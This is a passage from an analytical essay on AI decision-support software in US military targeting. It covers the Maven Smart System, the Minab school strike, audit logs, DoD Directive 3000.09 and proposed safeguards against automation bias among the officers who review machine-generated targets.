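The logs would have to cover refusals and ordinary days as well as disasters. Investigators would also need a record of the database as it stood on the day of the strike, since someone may correct an entry afterwards. In Iran, they would have trouble finding strikes made without the software for comparison. Foreign Policy In Focus's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a report that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes there. Investigators could at least compare busy and quiet shifts.

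Such logs may not exist. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car. The US hit more than 85 targets that night, and Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped to identify them. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi. When Airwars and the *Independent* asked about AI's role, a spokesperson said there was "no indication" of its use at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those 85.

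The two answers are hard to reconcile. If the military cannot tell whether a strike used AI, the lack of any indication that it did means very little. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target, so investigators may not have asked. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, argues in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike. Keeping track seems technically feasible, because Whitworth's agency already puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence products. The label would have to stay attached as the information passed from the analyst to the target list and then to the aircraft.

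AI companies may not know whether their models contributed to a particular strike. The Smart System has used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used…* (2026).

Even complete logs would leave some questions open. They could show that an officer had a satellite image on the screen for three minutes, but not whether the officer looked at it. They would not show whether a man killed in Gaza had belonged to Hamas. Establishing that would take evidence from outside the system that marked him. The logs would also contain little evidence of a commander's successful restraint, because a target that nobody proposed for approval may never be recorded.

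Investigators could learn more about Minab from the date the school's site first appeared on a target list than from any other entry. If the site was there before anyone used Maven, the software repeated a human mistake, and the main question is why nobody had corrected it since. If Maven put it there in the days before the war, investigators would need to know what the officer who approved it could see on the screen, and how many other sites were waiting for approval.

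## Rules, training and design meant to protect human judgement

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also allows some weapons, after extra review, to select and engage targets with no further human action. In June 2026, with the findings on Minab still unpublished, a Defense Department official cited the directive but went further than it does, saying that the military keeps a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

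Governments and researchers have proposed many other ways to protect human judgement, from treaties to questions that pop up on a screen. Few have been tested to see whether they help officers reject more wrong recommendations without also rejecting more right ones.

### The Pentagon's directive

The phrase "appropriate levels" goes back to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgement depends on the situation. This is reasonable, since a crew facing a ballistic missile has seconds and the planners of a strike on a fixed building may have days. But a commander can also call 20 seconds per building appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon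 missed a chance to remove the ambiguity when it revised the directive in January 2023.

The Department of Defense's revised *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* makes it clearer that recommendation software falls outside the policy. It excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", an item missing from the 2012 list of exclusions. If an officer picks the first building on a list from Maven and a pilot bombs it, a person selected the target under the directive's definitions, even if the officer never opened the file. The officer still has a general duty to use "appropriate care", which the department requires of people who authorise or direct weapons covered by the directive, but that duty sets no standard for the software.

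There are two proposals for closing this gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring the software under the directive. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would explicitly extend the directive to decision support. They want one identified person accountable for each engagement, legal reviews of the software, records of its reasoning, and a careful human review of every machine-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. These reviews would be slow, since spending 15 minutes on each of 1,000 targets at each of three stages would take 750 hours.

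On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text. According to Small Wars Journal, the judgement requirement has long caused friction between officials who want to buy systems quickly and those who review them on legal and ethical grounds, and the update might relax it for lower-risk systems. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, point out that the memorandum places accountability in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

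Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee's defence bill would go further by writing "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The bill would also require records of how systems selected targets, and a central file of failures and near misses. NOTUS adds that it would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without such judgement, which seems to cover the planning tools that the directive leaves out. However, the bill does not specify what that judgement must consist of. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's framework would become law.

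A clearer rule would still need people to carry it out. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not match the department's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after it entered service. The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, but if the department doesn't monitor a system, it cannot know how well its officers catch the system's mistakes.

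### Judgement or control

Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 began circulating in 2013. Just Security considers it equally ambiguous, but control and judgement are different things. An officer who studies a site for an hour and then fires a missile that nobody can recall has exercised judgement but has no control after the launch. If the officer can abort the strike but doesn't know what the missile is heading for, they have control without the information needed to judge. Recommendation software leaves the officer's control intact, because nothing happens without approval, but it puts their judgement at risk. "Judgement" is therefore the more useful word here, provided that somebody specifies what it requires.

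The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has tried to combine them. Its 2025 draft text refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". But the draft concerns weapons that can engage targets without human intervention, so it has the same gap as the American directive. The UN had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026, and Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over definitions.

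The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the text that most directly addresses the subject, but it is not binding. The United States launched it in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". This provision at least identifies the problem, but it rests on the assumption that training solves it.

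Officers on duty need more specific guidance than any of these texts gives. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the wordings that Australia's allies use and offers five draft procedures for units, because formal doctrine does not yet include any.

### What training can be credited with

Skitka's experiment is still the most direct test of whether teaching people about automation bias reduces it. The lesson reduced commission errors but not omission errors. West Point cadets who had taken AI courses did better, but they were not assigned to the courses at random, so their results don't establish that the courses were the reason.

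The presidential memorandum orders a curriculum to teach national security staff about the capabilities and limitations of current AI. General knowledge may help an officer ask better questions, but she will still not know how often a particular program mistakes a clinic for a barracks. The Patriot crews had little training on false alarms, despite plenty of training on their system. A more promising course would give officers 100 old recommendations from the program they are about to use, including its worst mistakes, and show them the right answer after each. It would take no time from a shift, but officers would have to repeat it whenever an update changed how the program behaved.

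Training cannot supply evidence that is missing from the file. Yee-Kuang Heng, who writes about decisions to go to war, therefore treats education as one of three remedies, alongside people whose job is to challenge assumptions and institutions that keep audit trails. Heng argues for all three in an article but does not test them.

Preserving skills has a more obvious drawback. The Senate bill would have the Pentagon study how AI affects "essential warfighter skills". If officers lose the ability to write an assessment or a plan, the remedy is to make them do it by hand regularly, which uses up some of the time the software saved.

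### Explaining the advice, or hiding it at first

Designers have mostly tried to help by adding explanations to the program's output, but explanations can increase misplaced trust. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants trusted an automated aid more after learning why it might make mistakes, even though the researchers had told them that it made twice as many errors as the participants did. Perhaps mistakes seem less alarming when people know the reason for them. This may also partly explain how the Israeli personnel responded to fuller information.

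The opposite approach is to withhold the program's answer until the officer has given one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and two others that interrupt the user in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their participants were members of the public choosing healthier ingredients for a meal. As a group, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants also liked them less, which matters in a headquarters where senior users can demand a simpler screen.

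Several of the experiments with military tasks used this safeguard without presenting it as one. Participants in Holbrook's experiments and in the aircraft task gave their own answer before they saw any advice, yet Holbrook's participants still usually deferred to the advice. Answering first evidently does not protect people who have little confidence in their answer. These experiments also do not show how much it protects anyone, because none had a comparison group that saw the advice first.

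Experts with good evidence also sometimes defer to AI. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Rosbach and others in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts abandoned their own estimate for the AI's, which improved the result 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Time pressure did not make them defer more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

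In a targeting cell, an officer could look at the image of a building the program has picked and record what it appears to be before seeing the program's label. The officer would still know that the program had picked the building, but the headquarters could weaken that hint by mixing in buildings it had not picked. A full independent assessment of 200 targets takes 50 hours at 15 minutes each, so a busy headquarters might require it only for a random tenth, which takes five hours. Most targets would then lack the safeguard, but commanders would see how often their officers and the program disagree.

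### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias that call for different remedies. In the weak kind, people never look at evidence that contradicts the machine, as when an officer approves a strike without opening the image. In the strong kind, they look at the evidence and follow the machine anyway, as when an officer opens the image, sees a playground and assumes the recommendation must rest on other information. A log of whether officers opened the image would detect only the weak kind.

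Jovchevski and colleagues recommend "epistemic friction", meaning small obstacles that make people think before they accept an answer. One tool is the reflection machine, which questions the user about a decision without offering its own. It might ask, "What would you expect to see here if this were a school?" The other presents defeaters, the philosophers' term for reasons that undermine a belief. A defeater may count against the conclusion, such as children's paintings on a wall, or against its source, such as a record that nobody has updated for ten years. Defeaters that count against a source in this way would be easy to automate, because a program can read the date on a record.

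They argue that strong automation bias is wrong even apart from the bad decisions it causes. People who set aside their own assessment merely because a machine disagrees no longer act on their own reasons, and they fail in a duty to exercise judgement when lives are at stake. This suggests that such deference is wrong even when the machine is right, since the officer who ignored the playground would have ignored it either way.

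A critic could reply that the people in the building care whether the decision is correct, and that an officer's autonomy is a poor reason to accept more deaths. Jovchevski and colleagues partly answer this objection by accepting that deference is not wrong in itself, and that it may be rational when a system is reliably and significantly better than people at a task that people cannot check. For targeting, much depends on whether anybody has shown that the program is better than people at judging this kind of target in this war. If nobody has, the officer who sees a playground has a good reason to stop, whichever view of autonomy is correct.

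Friction also becomes less effective with repetition. People learn to click through a question that appears 200 times a day, and spending two minutes on each one would take nearly seven hours. Asking only about the riskiest tenth would take 40 minutes, but a person or program would first have to identify that tenth.

### Second reviewers, limits and dissent

A second reviewer helps only if the two can make different mistakes. Suppose each officer catches 60 per cent of wrong recommendations and refuses 10 per cent of right ones, and either can stop a strike. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they stop 84 per cent of the wrong strikes and 19 per cent of the right ones, which raises *D* from 0.50 to 0.65. If they read the same incomplete file, the second may add almost nothing. Skitka's co-pilots, who shared one task and one screen, did not reduce errors.

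The software could relieve the pressure to rush by sending each officer only as many recommendations as there is time to check, which is 32 per eight-hour shift at 15 minutes each. A commander who wanted 200 checked per shift would need seven officers. The commander, who can assign more reviewers, would then see the shortage, and a captain would not have to make up for it by reading faster. For buildings, the main drawback is delay, but a mobile launcher may leave while the recommendation waits for review. Any workable limit would need an exception for urgent targets, and a commander in a hurry could use it for targets that are not urgent.

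Neither measure helps officers who are afraid to refuse. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted programs that predict reoffending but preferred to use them because this reduced the risk to themselves. American doctors who depart from the advice of NarxCare, a program that influences prescribing, may be marked as overprescribers. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, since these people may not trust the machine. Training them to be sceptical would not change their behaviour. An army could make refusing no harder than approving, and hide individual refusals from those who write promotion reports. It would still need to log refusals for investigators, and to avoid setting a target for them, since officers could meet it by refusing at random.

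For each safeguard, the table gives the rough burden over one shift with 200 recommendations and the closest thing to a test on military users.

| Safeguard | Extra time on the shift | Evidence from military users |
|---|---|---|
| Training about automation bias | None, but hours beforehand | Cadets did better than the public, for reasons nobody has isolated |
| Fuller information about the advice | Reading time | It raised Israeli personnel's acceptance of software; its effect on errors is unknown |
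| Own assessment first | 50 hours | Cadets answered first, with no comparison group |
| A reflection question each time | Nearly 7 hours | No known test |
| Separate second review | 50 hours | No known test in targeting |
| Limit of 32 per officer | None, but 168 wait if only one officer is on duty | No known test |

### Central Command's changes after Minab

Central Command has reportedly responded differently, by having AI check the intelligence. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System since the strike. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity and follow stricter procedures when they refresh planned targets before a strike.

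Using more AI suits what seems to have gone wrong, even though the failure involved AI. Semafor reports that before Minab, people reviewed targets 24 to 48 hours ahead of a strike and could send a suspicious one for automated comparison of satellite images. The software looked for changes only after a person had flagged a target, but now it can flag targets itself. It can also use public information, which is independent of the old record.

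How much this helps depends on what people do with the warnings. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned targets are civilian sites that old records list as military, and a checker flags 80 per cent of those 20 and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the rest. It flags 114 sites, of which 16 are real errors. Specialists who spend four hours on each flagged site need 456 hours, compared with 4,000 to examine every target. But four civilian sites remain among the 886 without a flag, and officers may treat the lack of a flag as clearance. This omission error would become more tempting as the checker improved.

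The changes also do not fix the underlying problem, because Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed changes at the Minab site years before, and investigators blamed systems that did not communicate with each other. Connecting those systems and assigning someone to correct the records might prevent more such strikes than a better warning on the final screen. Central Command has not published how many errors the new checks have caught.

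Feffer asks why there is no equally clear public requirement to slow down after grave civilian harm. One such rule would make the staff recheck every target that came from the same source as a mistaken one before striking any of them. Commanders would resist this rule because it would interrupt a campaign. But after the second Patriot accident in 2003, commanders who had no such rule withdrew the batteries' authority to fire altogether, so a narrower rule agreed beforehand could disrupt operations less than an improvised one.

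### Whether a human reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, objects to relying on human overseers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing to the person in charge. The Pentagon official's statement to NOTUS fits this description because it places responsibility for lawful use on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

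The usual argument against removing the reviewer is that there is no later check, so even an inattentive officer who stops 30 per cent of wrong strikes saves lives that would otherwise be lost. Horowitz, who worked on the directive at the Pentagon before the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by requiring in law that a human make the decision to use force.

The reply is sound once an army has the software, but Green's concern is with the earlier decision to adopt it. An army that didn't count on a reviewer to catch errors might insist on a program that gets 20 recommendations in 1,000 wrong, while one that did might accept a program that gets 100 wrong. If the reviewer caught 60 of those, 40 wrong strikes would go ahead, twice as many as with the better program and no reviewer. Dismissing the reviewer at that point would make things worse, but the army accepted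 the worse program because it trusted the reviewer.

Green would require agencies to show evidence that their proposed human oversight works, and to submit that evidence for public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Secrecy makes public approval difficult for targeting software, though a legislative committee could examine the evidence in private. An army could gather the evidence before buying a program by testing it in an exercise with planted errors, at the speed and staffing it expects in war, and calculating *D* for its own officers. If they scored 0.1, the army could still keep them in the role, but it would have to judge the program almost as if it ran without human oversight.
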